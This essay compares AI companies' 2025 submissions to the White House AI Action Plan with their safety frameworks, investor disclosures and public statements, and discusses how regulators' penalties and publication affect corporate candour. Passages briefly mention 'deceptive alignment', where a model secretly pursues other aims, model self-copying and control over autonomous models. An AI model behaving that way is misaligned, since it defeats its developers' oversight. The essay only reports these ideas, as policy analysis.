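A request for information shows how competing companies answer the same question, which a senator's questioning of one executive can't do. On February 6, 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited anyone to suggest what should go into a national "AI Action Plan". NITRD, the federal computing research programme that helped run the request, has published 10,068 of the replies. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic all replied, so we can compare their answers with each other and with what each company was telling other people at the time.

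### What the five companies asked for

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the company's 15-page submission. Anthropic's (2025) has 10 pages, and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) has 12. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes Meta's and Microsoft's submissions, and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists their main requests. "CBRN" in the table means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

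| Company | Main requests | Risks it named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal law overriding state AI laws; freedom to train on copyrighted work; more power lines and data centers | Manipulated Chinese models; stolen technology; briefly, cyber and CBRN |
| Google | The same three, plus looser export controls and no liability for customers' misuse | Misuse; cyber and CBRN; energy shortages |
| Meta | No export controls on open models; government use of open models; freedom to train on copyrighted work | China setting the world's AI standards |
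| Microsoft | A modern power grid; access to government data; laws against deepfake fraud | Deepfake fraud; threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Anthropic | Government testing of powerful models; stricter chip export controls; 50 more gigawatts of power | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; stolen models; economic upheaval |

OpenAI offered to work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and wanted protection from state liability laws in return. Google asked officials to create voluntary tests. Anthropic wrote that the law should require developers like itself to test their models if evidence showed that AI posed critical national security risks. It added that the government first needed to be able to gather that evidence.

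Google and Anthropic also disagreed about what companies should reveal. Google urged the government to oppose disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or show adversaries how to bypass a model's protections. Anthropic said it was essential to encourage companies to share more about how they develop and test their models.

Several companies described specific failings of a competitor, the Chinese firm DeepSeek, which had just released a powerful free model called R1. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud, but it gave no safety test results for its own models. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons. It also reported "concerning improvements" in the ability of its own newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to help with parts of biological weapons development.

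Anthropic had already published this finding in February, and the finding supported the company's request for government testing, so this is less of an admission against interest than it looks. Anthropic added that exercises with the American and British government AI institutes had confirmed the finding, which is a better reason to believe it.

### Counting the word "safety"

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a newsletter column written a few days after the deadline, reported that the word "safety" appears once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and never in Meta's. The count is right for Google, but OpenAI used the word three times, though never to warn of any danger. One use is in the name of the US AI Safety Institute. In the other two, OpenAI asks the government to represent American companies in "safety and security standards bodies" and to encourage "pro-growth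 safety and security policies" abroad.

Counting uses of "safety" is a poor measure of how much a company said about risk. Anthropic used the word three times, twice in the names of government institutes and once in the title of a report it cited. OpenAI used it equally often, although Anthropic's submission devotes about four pages to national security risks. Platformer recognises this, and compares Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter. (The column's author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) Google wrote about misuse and "safeguards" without using the word "safety".

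OpenAI's five-page introduction mentions AI risks in a passage about DeepSeek, although another newsletter, Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, states that it never mentions them. About half of OpenAI's uses of the word "risk" refer to Chinese models, stolen technology or diverted chips. OpenAI briefly mentions danger from frontier models, the most advanced ones, a few times in a list of things that a voluntary partnership might do. One of these mentions includes "cyber, CBRN" in brackets.

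Carvão and colleagues at Harvard took a more systematic approach, reading 45 submissions closely and using a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort all 10,068. They set aside 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from big technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and 9,318 from everyone else. Gemini gave most of these submissions two of six labels, which included "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk".

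In their close reading, Carvão and colleagues describe OpenAI and Meta as accelerationists, who want fast development and few rules. They place Microsoft among the advocates of "responsible AI" and call Anthropic the most vocal safety advocate. They find that the rest of the industry largely failed to argue for safety.

In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 85% of these labels, which suggests the sorting is fairly repeatable. But two models can make the same mistake, and the researchers give no overall error rate. They may also have affected the results by telling Gemini to use the label "national security hawk" for any comment that stressed American leadership in a global race. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, so a company could get the label by repeating the question.

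They also misquote Anthropic as warning that the theft of a single model could "collapse the export control regime". Anthropic wrote that such a theft could "significantly harm" the regime.

### What the companies were saying elsewhere

By March 2025 all five companies had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and "model autonomy", which includes a model's ability to copy or improve itself. The submission mentions cyberattacks and CBRN weapons but not persuasion or model autonomy.

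OpenAI also left a recent result out of a submission it sent to the White House. Sixteen days earlier, on February 25, 2025, it had published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its research tool called deep research. Several tests in the card suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic had a similar finding and included it in its own submission.

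Transformer argues that OpenAI's submission would not give readers an accurate impression of what the company's leaders expected. The same issue quotes OpenAI's chief people officer, Julia Villagra, as seeing "a very real possibility" that AI would be destabilizing without preparation. Lehane, by contrast, told Axios that the biggest risk might be "missing out on the opportunity". An OpenAI employee known as Roon defended the submission, saying, "I think they are crafting their communication to the audience here". That describes a strategic answer, although Roon may have had no part in writing the submission.

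The other companies were selective too. Google's Frontier Safety Framework describes two kinds of warning threshold, one for misuse and one for "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but secretly pursues others. Google's submission covers only misuse. Anthropic's submission doesn't mention AI that could automate AI research, which its framework covered. The closest the submission comes is a proposal to study how to keep "sufficient control" over models that act with great independence.

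In its framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce. Meta told the White House that open models, which anyone can download and modify, were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Platformer notes that Meta didn't mention that researchers had used its Llama models to build applications for the Chinese military. This counts against Meta's argument, but it had been in the news for months, so the omission hid little from officials.

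In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Meta was again promoting open models as an answer to Chinese competitors. These changes came months apart, so they don't show that Meta disbelieved what it told the White House.

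The companies' public summaries of their submissions differ slightly from the originals. Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but in its public summary it expected that such AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". OpenAI's submission mentions people's freedom to benefit from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI's summary says "AI as it advances" instead of AGI. Anthropic's wording was bolder in public and OpenAI's was bolder to the government, though ordinary editing could explain both differences.

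### How much the question explains

According to NITRD, the White House's plan was to set out the actions needed to sustain American "AI dominance" and prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. The White House did not ask the companies how dangerous their products were, and Vice President Vance had said in February that the future of AI wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Given these priorities, it is not surprising that the companies wrote about power lines and state laws.

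Companies discussed risk when officials asked about it. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, asked about open models, including the safety issues they raise. Meta (2024) devoted about nine pages to that question. Google (2024) told the agency that developers should address "safety and harm prior to deployment". Before Britain's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) said it was building AI "with responsibility and safety as a priority".

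But Donald Trump had since replaced Joe Biden as president, so the companies faced a different audience as well as a different question. A voluntary questionnaire for the G7 group of large economies is a better comparison, because companies answered it under Trump. Its first question is how a company classifies AI risks. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published a month after the White House deadline, accordingly opens with a section on identifying and evaluating those risks. But Microsoft's tone may have changed less than the other companies'. Microsoft (2024) stressed "responsible AI" to the Biden administration, and its 2025 submission stressed trust.

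The question can't explain everything, though, because the White House notice listed topics that answers might cover. Open Source Initiative's *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* mentions two of them, open source development and data privacy. The list also included risks, governance, and technical and safety standards. Anthropic's answer to the same notice discussed biological weapons at length.

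The question therefore largely explains what the companies emphasized, but OpenAI could have reported its February test result under one of the listed topics. Leaving it out made the answer less than candid, though it wasn't concealment, because the result was on OpenAI's own website.

Google later raised frontier risks in its own policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. It proposed a standards body that would check developers' security practices before they released frontier models and oversee annual independent audits. This goes well beyond the voluntary tests Google had requested in 2025. A company also has an interest in choosing which risks to discuss. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google treats frontier risks as exceptional and leaves other harms mostly to existing law.

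### Lobbying out of public view

Companies know that journalists and competitors may read their public submissions to governments. Their private statements to officials usually become public only through leaks or freedom-of-information requests. In June 2023 TIME magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the previous September, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. OpenAI had argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a category that carries strict legal duties. The European Parliament's draft later took much the same approach, although Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for it.

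The paper shows OpenAI pressing privately for lighter rules than its best-known statements suggested, but its private and public positions are compatible. TIME contrasted the paper with Sam Altman's public calls for regulation. However, the licensing he proposed to the US Senate in May 2023 was for models above a capability threshold, and GPT-3 was already two years old when OpenAI wrote to the EU. Altman had also said publicly that the EU draft would be "over-regulating".

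A company can also leave an unpopular request to a coalition. AI Progress (2025), whose members include all five companies, wrote to the White House to stress the importance of existing copyright law to American AI. Anthropic's own submission never mentions copyright, so someone who read only that would not know the company belonged to a group lobbying on the subject. AI Progress listed its members, so this wasn't astroturfing, but an official would have had to find its letter among 10,068 submissions.

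OpenAI made its copyright argument to the White House in its own name, and worded it more carefully than it had in 2023. That year, it told the Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies" of what they learn from. It told the White House that its models "are trained to not replicate works for consumption by the public". The later statement describes an aim of training, so examples of copied text don't refute it as easily.

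### What investors hear

Publicly traded American companies have to describe their main risks in their annual reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned in March 2025 and published no such reports, but Microsoft and Meta did.

In its report for the year to June 2024, Microsoft warned that methods of training AI "may be flawed" and that AI systems might produce illegal, inaccurate or otherwise harmful content. It also said that poor practices, by Microsoft or others, could harm individuals, customers or society. In its report for 2024, filed about six weeks before the White House deadline, Meta told investors that generative AI exposed the company to risks including harmful content, misinformation, bias and cybersecurity failures. Its submission to the White House then argued for open models and, by Platformer's count, did not use the word "safety".

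In Coleman's study of renewable fuel, oil companies told the regulator about more harms than they disclosed to investors. Meta seems to have done the reverse, but the harms were different. The oil companies described what a rule would do to them, whereas Meta described what its products might do to other people and what that might cost its shareholders. In both cases, the government heard more about the harm that regulation could do.

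These general warnings, written partly as protection against lawsuits, reveal little about what Microsoft or Meta believed. The statement that AI "may be flawed" would be true of almost any model, and neither company said how likely these harms were. Reports of specific tests on specific models are far more useful to a regulator, and OpenAI and Anthropic included such reports in their system cards.

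### One speaker and two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) identifies when speaking to two audiences at once makes a speaker more honest. In its model, the speaker knows which of two things is true, and each listener wants to act on the truth. The speaker cares how each listener acts, and its total gain is the sum of its gains from the two.

Suppose an AI company knows whether its new model is powerful or weak. The table shows how much the company gains when its listeners believe the truth instead of the opposite. A negative number means the company would do better if they were wrong.

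| Who hears the statement | Model is powerful | Model is weak | Can the statement be honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | −3 | +3 | No |
| Investors alone | +5 | −2 | No |
| Regulator and investors together | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Security agency alone | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Security agency and general public together | −2 | +4 | No |

A statement can be honest only if neither number in its row is negative. Otherwise the company would lie in one of the two cases, and listeners who know this would learn nothing from what it said.

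The company wants the regulator to think the model is weak and investors to think it is powerful, so in private it would lie to the regulator about a powerful model and to investors about a weak one. If both hear the same statement, either lie would leave the company worse off. Calling a powerful model weak gains 3 with the regulator but loses 5 with investors, while calling a weak model powerful gains 2 with investors but loses 3 with the regulator. The public statement can therefore be honest even though neither private one could be. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

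In the last two rows, the company stops being honest when a second listener is added. The company benefits from telling a security agency the truth, because the agency can help protect a powerful model from thieves. But the public may demand a ban if it learns how powerful the model is, which would lower the company's payoff by 3. If the public is listening, the company will call a powerful model weak, and the agency can no longer trust what it hears. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. It can happen only if the company would have lied to one of the listeners in private, because if it would be honest with each of them separately, both numbers in the combined row must be at least zero.

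The 2025 evidence on risk seems closer to a set of private conversations than to either of these cases. The submissions, system cards and annual reports were all public, but they were mostly written for different readers. OpenAI could tell specialists about biological threats and the White House about Chinese competition without either audience restraining what the company told the other. For one audience to have that effect, people have to read the documents side by side, as Transformer partly did.

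Comparing what an AI company tells governments with what it tells investors is a good test of honesty only when the two audiences give it opposite incentives, and often they don't. If investors believe that powerful AI is close, they may put in more money, and if the White House believes it, the company may get power lines, government contracts and faster permits. A company that makes the same bold forecast to both may be sincere and may be right, but its consistency is little evidence of sincerity or accuracy, since exaggerating would have helped it with both audiences.

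Subversion may better describe what happens with security details. Google argued that disclosure could give adversaries a "roadmap" for getting around a model's protections. Anthropic asked for classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, and has since written both public and private versions of its risk reports. Companies may well be more candid with an agency that can keep the information secret. But they could also cite security to withhold a result that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders who can't see the result couldn't tell the difference.

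## Compulsory requests and penalties for false answers

A regulator with the right legal power can order a company to hand over a result it would rather keep secret, and fine it for a false answer. How much this improves the answers depends heavily on how likely the regulator is to detect a false one.

### When a false answer pays

Suppose the safety agency orders the battery maker to report every fire it knows of, and the law sets a $50 million fine for a false answer. The firm knows of 40 fires. If it reports five, the agency will drop its planned rule, and the firm will avoid spending $2 a cell on 10 million cells, or $20 million. A firm that cares only about money will lie if

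gain > chance of detection × penalty.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does the lie pay? | Fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $25 million | No | More than $40 million |
| 10% | $5 million | Yes, by $15 million | More than $200 million |
| 2% | $1 million | Yes, by $19 million | More than $1 billion |

At a 2% chance of detection, doubling the fine from $50 million to $100 million adds only $1 million to the expected cost of lying. A $1 billion fine would in theory deter the lie, but it might bankrupt the firm, and few legislatures would allow it for one wrong number. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would deter the lie without increasing the fine.

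In the table, the firm keeps its $20 million even if the agency catches it. If the agency could impose the rule after all and recover the whole saving, getting caught would cost the firm $70 million instead of $50 million. Lying would then stop being profitable once the chance of detection passed about 29%, rather than 40%, but it would still be profitable at 10%.

For real firms, the penalty for lying may also include losing the regulator's trust or an executive going to prison. A lie may also fail to change the decision. If reporting five fires only raised the chance of escaping the rule by a quarter, the expected gain would be $5 million, the same as the expected loss from a 10% chance of a $50 million fine. Many wrong answers are unintentional, and a fine can reduce these only by making it worthwhile for firms to check their figures.

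### TikTok's count of parental controls

In 2023 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, was preparing a report on how video platforms protect children. It wanted to know how many people used Family Pairing, a TikTok feature that lets parents link their account to a teenager's and control some of the teenager's settings. Ofcom's *Final Decision* (2024) describes the exchange with TikTok in unusual detail.

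Ofcom had to tell TikTok what information it wanted and why, and to keep the demand proportionate to that purpose. It sent a draft on June 2 and gave the company two weeks to comment. On July 6 it sent the final notice, giving TikTok six weeks to answer some questions and eight to answer the rest, and warned that the answers had to be on time, complete and accurate. TikTok asked for two more weeks on each deadline, mainly because senior staff were on holiday. It made the second request on the day the answers were due. Ofcom allowed 12 extra days for the first set and four for the second.

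On September 4 TikTok supplied daily counts of the accounts using Family Pairing from April to June. At the end of October, Ofcom told the company which information it planned to publish, and asked whether it was accurate and whether any of it was confidential. What happened next took a month:

- November 10: one TikTok team noticed anomalies in the system that had produced the counts.
- November 13: TikTok asked Ofcom not to publish the figures, and raised no doubts about their accuracy.
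- November 18: the first team told a second team about the anomalies.
- November 30: Ofcom replied that it still intended to publish.
- December 1: TikTok told Ofcom that the figures were wrong.

The people who wrote to Ofcom on November 13 may not have known what their colleagues had found three days earlier, although the timing looks bad. The error also made TikTok look worse. The new figures it produced in March 2024 were higher, and it called the old ones "essentially an under-count". A firm trying to impress a child-safety regulator has no obvious reason to understate how many families use its safety feature. Ofcom found no evidence that TikTok had acted deliberately or recklessly.

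Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million anyway, for checking its figures carelessly and for waiting three weeks to report the problem. Ofcom had to remove the figures from its report, and TikTok was unable to correct one of its answers. The published decision redacts both the wrong figures and the new ones, so outsiders can't tell how large the error was.

### Facebook's answer about WhatsApp

Facebook needed the European Commission's approval to buy WhatsApp in 2014. One issue was whether Facebook could automatically match people's Facebook and WhatsApp accounts, which would make it easier to combine their data. Facebook said in its application that it couldn't do this reliably. The Commission sent a request for information on September 18, and Facebook repeated the claim in its reply five days later. The Commission approved the purchase on October 3.

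EU merger law allows two kinds of information request. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Commission makes a formal decision requiring an answer, the company can also be fined for answering incompletely or not at all. The September request was a simple one, so Facebook risked a fine for misleading the Commission but not for refusing to reply, although refusing might have delayed the deal.

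The truth emerged after Facebook sent the European Commission a paper in June 2016 about planned improvements to its products. According to the Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, these relied on a form of matching "that was not widely available in 2014", which implied that it had been available to some extent. The Commission sent three more requests for information and obtained internal documents. The Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) states that matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it.

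Facebook admitted negligence, and Fortune's *EU Fines Facebook $122 Million For ‘Misleading Information’ in Its WhatsApp Deal* (2017) quotes its statement that the errors were not intentional. The Commission called the breach "at least negligent", which left open whether anyone had meant to mislead it.

The Commission fined Facebook for the false answer, but Facebook kept WhatsApp. The Commission can reconsider an approval that rests on incorrect information, but in 2014 it had also examined what would happen if Facebook could match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts, and had still found no threat to competition. The false answer may therefore have gained Facebook very little. BEUC (2017), a European consumer organisation, welcomed the fine but regretted that the Commission hadn't reopened the case.

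### What the fines cost, and who found the errors

| | Facebook, 2017 | TikTok, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can you match accounts on the two services? | How many people use your parental controls? |
| Answer | Not reliably | Too low a number |
| How the error came to light | The company's own paper, then further requests | The company reported it |
| Fine | €110 million ($122 million) | £1.875 million |
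| Share of turnover | About 0.4% of worldwide turnover | About 0.1% of UK and EU turnover |
| Legal maximum | 1% of worldwide turnover | 5% of relevant revenue |

Facebook's fine was large by past standards. Under the previous EU rules, the Commission could impose at most €50,000 for a misleading answer, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). Ofcom's earlier fines were also smaller. The mobile network O2, for example, paid £150,000 in 2021, according to Stephenson Harwood, another law firm. But TikTok's fine equalled roughly ten hours of its UK and EU turnover, and Facebook's equalled less than two days of its worldwide turnover.

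Facebook exposed its own error when it wanted to use the matching, and TikTok reported its own shortly before publication, so neither regulator found the error by checking the answer. We can learn very little from these cases about how often regulators catch false answers, because undetected ones don't appear in the record. False statements about product features are also easier to expose than most, since the feature may later go on sale, while outsiders are unlikely to find an unpublished test result.

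Regulators that rely on firms to report their own errors have to give them a reason to do so. In its *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with a statutory information request*, Ofcom said the fine would have been "significantly higher" if TikTok had not reported the error, cooperated and improved its procedures. The maximum fine, based on the revenue TikTok declared, was about £22 million. If TikTok had expected to be fined that much if caught hiding the error, reporting it would have been cheaper as long as TikTok thought the chance of discovery was above about 8%. If it had expected only twice the fine it received, that threshold would have been 50%.

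### Compulsory reports of toxic releases

Each year thousands of US factories have to tell the EPA how much of each listed chemical they released. The EPA publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Company officials have to certify the reports, but the EPA doesn't require most factories to measure what comes out of their chimneys. Many estimate it with standard formulas.

In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared factories' reported air emissions of 12 chemicals with readings from EPA pollution monitors within 50 kilometres. Large falls in reported emissions didn't always come with similar falls in measured pollution. This suggests that some reports may be inaccurate, though monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from factories too small to report, and the weather affects their readings.

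Their other test used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many large sets of numbers. The expected share for a first digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

or about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. The pattern tends to appear when numbers range from very small to very large. A factory's emissions have to double to go from 100 pounds to 200, so many values begin with 1, but they need to grow by only 11% to go from 900 to 1,000. People who make numbers up rarely reproduce the pattern.

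De Marchi and Hamilton applied the test to chemicals whose monitor readings followed a similar declining pattern. The factories' reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, so they concluded that factories were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The factories were not necessarily dishonest, because rounding and crude formulas can also distort first digits.

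*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024), a later study, reached a more reassuring result. It examined 7,684 sites in areas that had suffered flooding disasters, found that their total releases fitted the expected pattern closely, and concluded that there was no widespread error or manipulation. That conclusion goes too far, because the study added all chemicals and all types of release together, so problems with the lead figures alone could easily have been hidden in the total. The test also can't detect consistent understatement. If every factory reported exactly half of what it released, the first digits would still follow Benford's law.

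Reporting may also have improved since the 1990s, at least for lead. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used the same kind of digit test on data from before and after the lead reporting rules changed in 2001, and found evidence of an improvement, which they called a puzzle.

Firms can get their figures badly wrong even when the truth would help them. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, that had reported releasing 1,954 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. The EPA assumes that a fifth of such a factory's chromium is hexavalent, the form that causes cancer, so it would have estimated that the factory released about 390 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016. The factory had told Oregon's regulator that it released 0.53 pounds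 that year.

The state's figure was right. Boeing had started counting the chromium in all the materials it bought but forgot to subtract what ended up on the aircraft or in its filters. EPA staff had already asked Boeing whether some of its figures were accurate, and Boeing had said they were. It agreed to correct the reports only after ProPublica's reporter worked out the mistake.

ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 factories whose reports implied the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that checked their reports and replied, 29% found errors in them. This rate can't be applied to the whole inventory because reporters chose the factories with the highest apparent risks, where overstatements are most likely. Companies are also much more willing to correct a figure that makes them look bad than one that makes them look good.

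Understatement may be the more serious problem for public health. The campaign news site Oil & Gas Watch described a study that found refineries had underreported emissions of benzene, which causes cancer, by a factor of up to 28. The study compared measured pollution with a model's predictions based on the reported emissions, so errors in the model or other sources of benzene could explain part of the gap.

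The EPA's penalties do little to prevent errors in either direction. According to ProPublica, when the agency punishes a company over the inventory, it is almost always for failing to file a report. A factory that files a wrong number is almost never punished, partly because the EPA can rarely prove the right number. Companies therefore have a much stronger legal incentive to file than to file accurately. Water pollution reports may have the same weakness. Beiglou, Gibbs and colleagues (2017), in *Applicability of Benford's Law to Compliance Assessment*, note that regulators have suggested that fraud in such reports is unlikely to be detected.

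### The laws that now apply to AI companies

Three recent laws penalise AI companies for certain false statements.

| Law | What can bring a penalty | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a Commission request about a general-purpose model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to fine since August 2, 2026 |
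| California's SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Missing reports or false statements by large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

No company appears to have been fined for a false answer under any of them by early December 2026. In Europe, at least, it is too soon to draw conclusions from this. The Commission took almost 11 months to fine Facebook after receiving the paper that revealed its false answer, and it had held its new power over AI developers for only four months.

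The EU law is the closest to an ordinary compulsory request. The Commission can request any information it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the Act. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines, and it may first discuss the request with the company. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. That would be enough to deter a lie worth €20 million if the chance of detection were above about 7%.

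California's law is broader in that it covers statements a company volunteers as well as required reports, but it applies only to catastrophic risk. That roughly means a danger that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false claim about whether models store copies of books would fall outside the law. OpenAI's failure to mention its biological test results to the White House in 2025 probably would too, because the law bans misleading statements and OpenAI left the results out.

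California's fines are also small. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. A company that gained $20 million from a lie would profit even if the state was certain to detect it, unless the attorney general could count the lie as many separate violations or the damage to the company's reputation was much larger than the fine.

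In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC is using older powers against unfair and deceptive business practices. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites Curi's unnamed source as saying that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials.

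Asking for marketing materials and incident records together is a sensible way to look for deception because the FTC can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. The source also said the agency planned to send demands to outside AI organisations. Checking the companies' answers against those organisations' documents would raise the chance of catching a false one.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

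The demands don't establish that any company deceived anyone. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Under its general powers, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek an order and fine the company for breaking it. Lying to the FTC during the investigation is a crime under section 1001.

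### Why liability can make firms say less

Lawyers often respond to the risk of a penalty by advising clients to say as little as possible. Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to volunteer, in a consultation, that its model did worryingly well on a biological weapons test. The goodwill it would earn is worth $50,000. Its lawyers see a 10% chance that the state will later call the wording misleading and win a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $100,000, so they advise the company to leave the result out.

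A fine that is far too small to stop a profitable lie can therefore still stop a voluntary admission, because a firm usually gains much less from the admission. California's law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This should reduce the lawyers' 10%, but an honest company may still have to pay for an investigation to prove its good faith.

The objection is weaker for compulsory requests, where a company can be fined for keeping quiet. Ofcom told firms that if they can't be sure an answer is complete and accurate, they should explain the problem and qualify the answer. A company following that advice would say more. But it can still read the question narrowly, or protect itself by sending everything it has and leaving the regulator to find the important information.

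Penalties can also discourage a firm from correcting an old answer, since the correction is proof of the offence. The EPA received 11,000 missing studies of toxic substances only after it offered to limit the penalties for withholding them. A partial amnesty gets the information out quickly, but if firms expect another one, they have less reason to report on time.

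## How publication changes what firms say

An agency that can't check a firm's answer itself can publish it and let other people try. Competitors, former employees, journalists and researchers will read it, and some of them may know things the agency doesn't. But publication also reveals the answer to everyone the firm would rather keep it from.

The battery maker faces both effects. Suppose again that a false count of fires would save it $20 million, that the fine is $50 million, and that the agency has a 10% chance of catching the lie by itself. The lie pays. Now suppose the agency publishes the count, and 30 outsiders who know something about battery fires each have a separate 2% chance of proving it wrong. The chance that somebody catches the firm is

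1 − 0.90 × 0.98³⁰ ≈ 51%,

so the expected fine is about $25 million and the lie no longer pays. This figure is generous to publication, because the outsiders' chances are unlikely to be separate. If none of them has seen the firm's records, thirty may be no better than one.

Publication has a different effect on the firm's fourth study, which shows that the fault is getting worse. The firm might be willing to show it to the agency's engineers, who would probably ask for more tests. But if the agency is going to publish the study, the firm's competitors and its customers' lawyers will read it too, so the firm has a stronger reason to withhold it unless the law requires the firm to disclose it. A published submission may therefore contain fewer lies but also less information.

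TikTok's dealings with Ofcom show some of each effect. The company first asked Ofcom not to publish its figures on parental controls. The day after Ofcom confirmed that it would publish them, TikTok admitted that the figures were wrong. The approaching publication may have prompted the correction.

### Scrutiny and selective environmental reports

Many companies voluntarily publish figures on their pollution and can choose which figures to include. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) examines which companies report mainly their milder impacts. It covers 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007.

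The measure scores selective disclosure as the gap between the percentage of its relevant environmental impacts that a company reports and the same percentage with each impact weighted by the damage it does. If a cement maker reports nine of its ten kinds of impact but leaves out the carbon dioxide that causes 80% of its damage, it has reported 90% of its impacts but only 20% of the damage. Its score is 70 percentage points. A company that reports all its impacts scores zero, and so does one that reports none.

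Marquis and colleagues found in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* that more damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. A likely reason is that, although big polluters have the most to hide, campaigners and journalists already watch them and would notice if a company's report left out its main emission.

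All the companies could publish whatever they liked, so that freedom doesn't explain why some were more selective than others. Companies seem to be less selective when someone able to spot a gap is looking for one. But the study can't fully separate scrutiny from other differences between companies. For example, a big polluter may already have to measure its main pollutant by law, so reporting it takes little extra work. The scores also depend on which impacts a company reports, and can't show whether its figures are right.

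In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, a summary of the study, Marquis and colleagues suggest that disclosure programmes tailor their requirements to the countries and institutions in which companies operate. A regulator following this advice would ask for the most detail from companies that nobody else scrutinises.

### Publishing a regulator's letters

The SEC has made a similar change to its own correspondence. Its staff review companies' filings and send the companies questions, such as why they counted a sale in one quarter and not the next, and the companies reply in writing. These letters were private unless somebody requested them under freedom-of-information law. In 2004 the SEC decided to publish both sides of the exchange after each review ends. A company can still ask the SEC to keep sensitive passages of its reply out of the public version, but the staff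 read the whole reply.

In *The Effect of Enforcement Transparency*, Duro, Heese and Ormazabal (2019) compared how share prices responded to earnings announcements that followed such a review, before and after the policy changed. Prices responded more strongly once the letters were public, which suggests that investors found the earnings figures more informative. Companies may have prepared their accounts more carefully because they knew outsiders could read the SEC's questions. Investors may also have learned from the letters how to interpret the accounts.

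This is encouraging for publication but is indirect evidence about candour, because share prices can't show whether companies became franker or more guarded in their replies to the SEC. A company might have improved its accounts while asking its lawyers to remove from its letters anything that a shareholder could use in court.

### What lobbyists say in private

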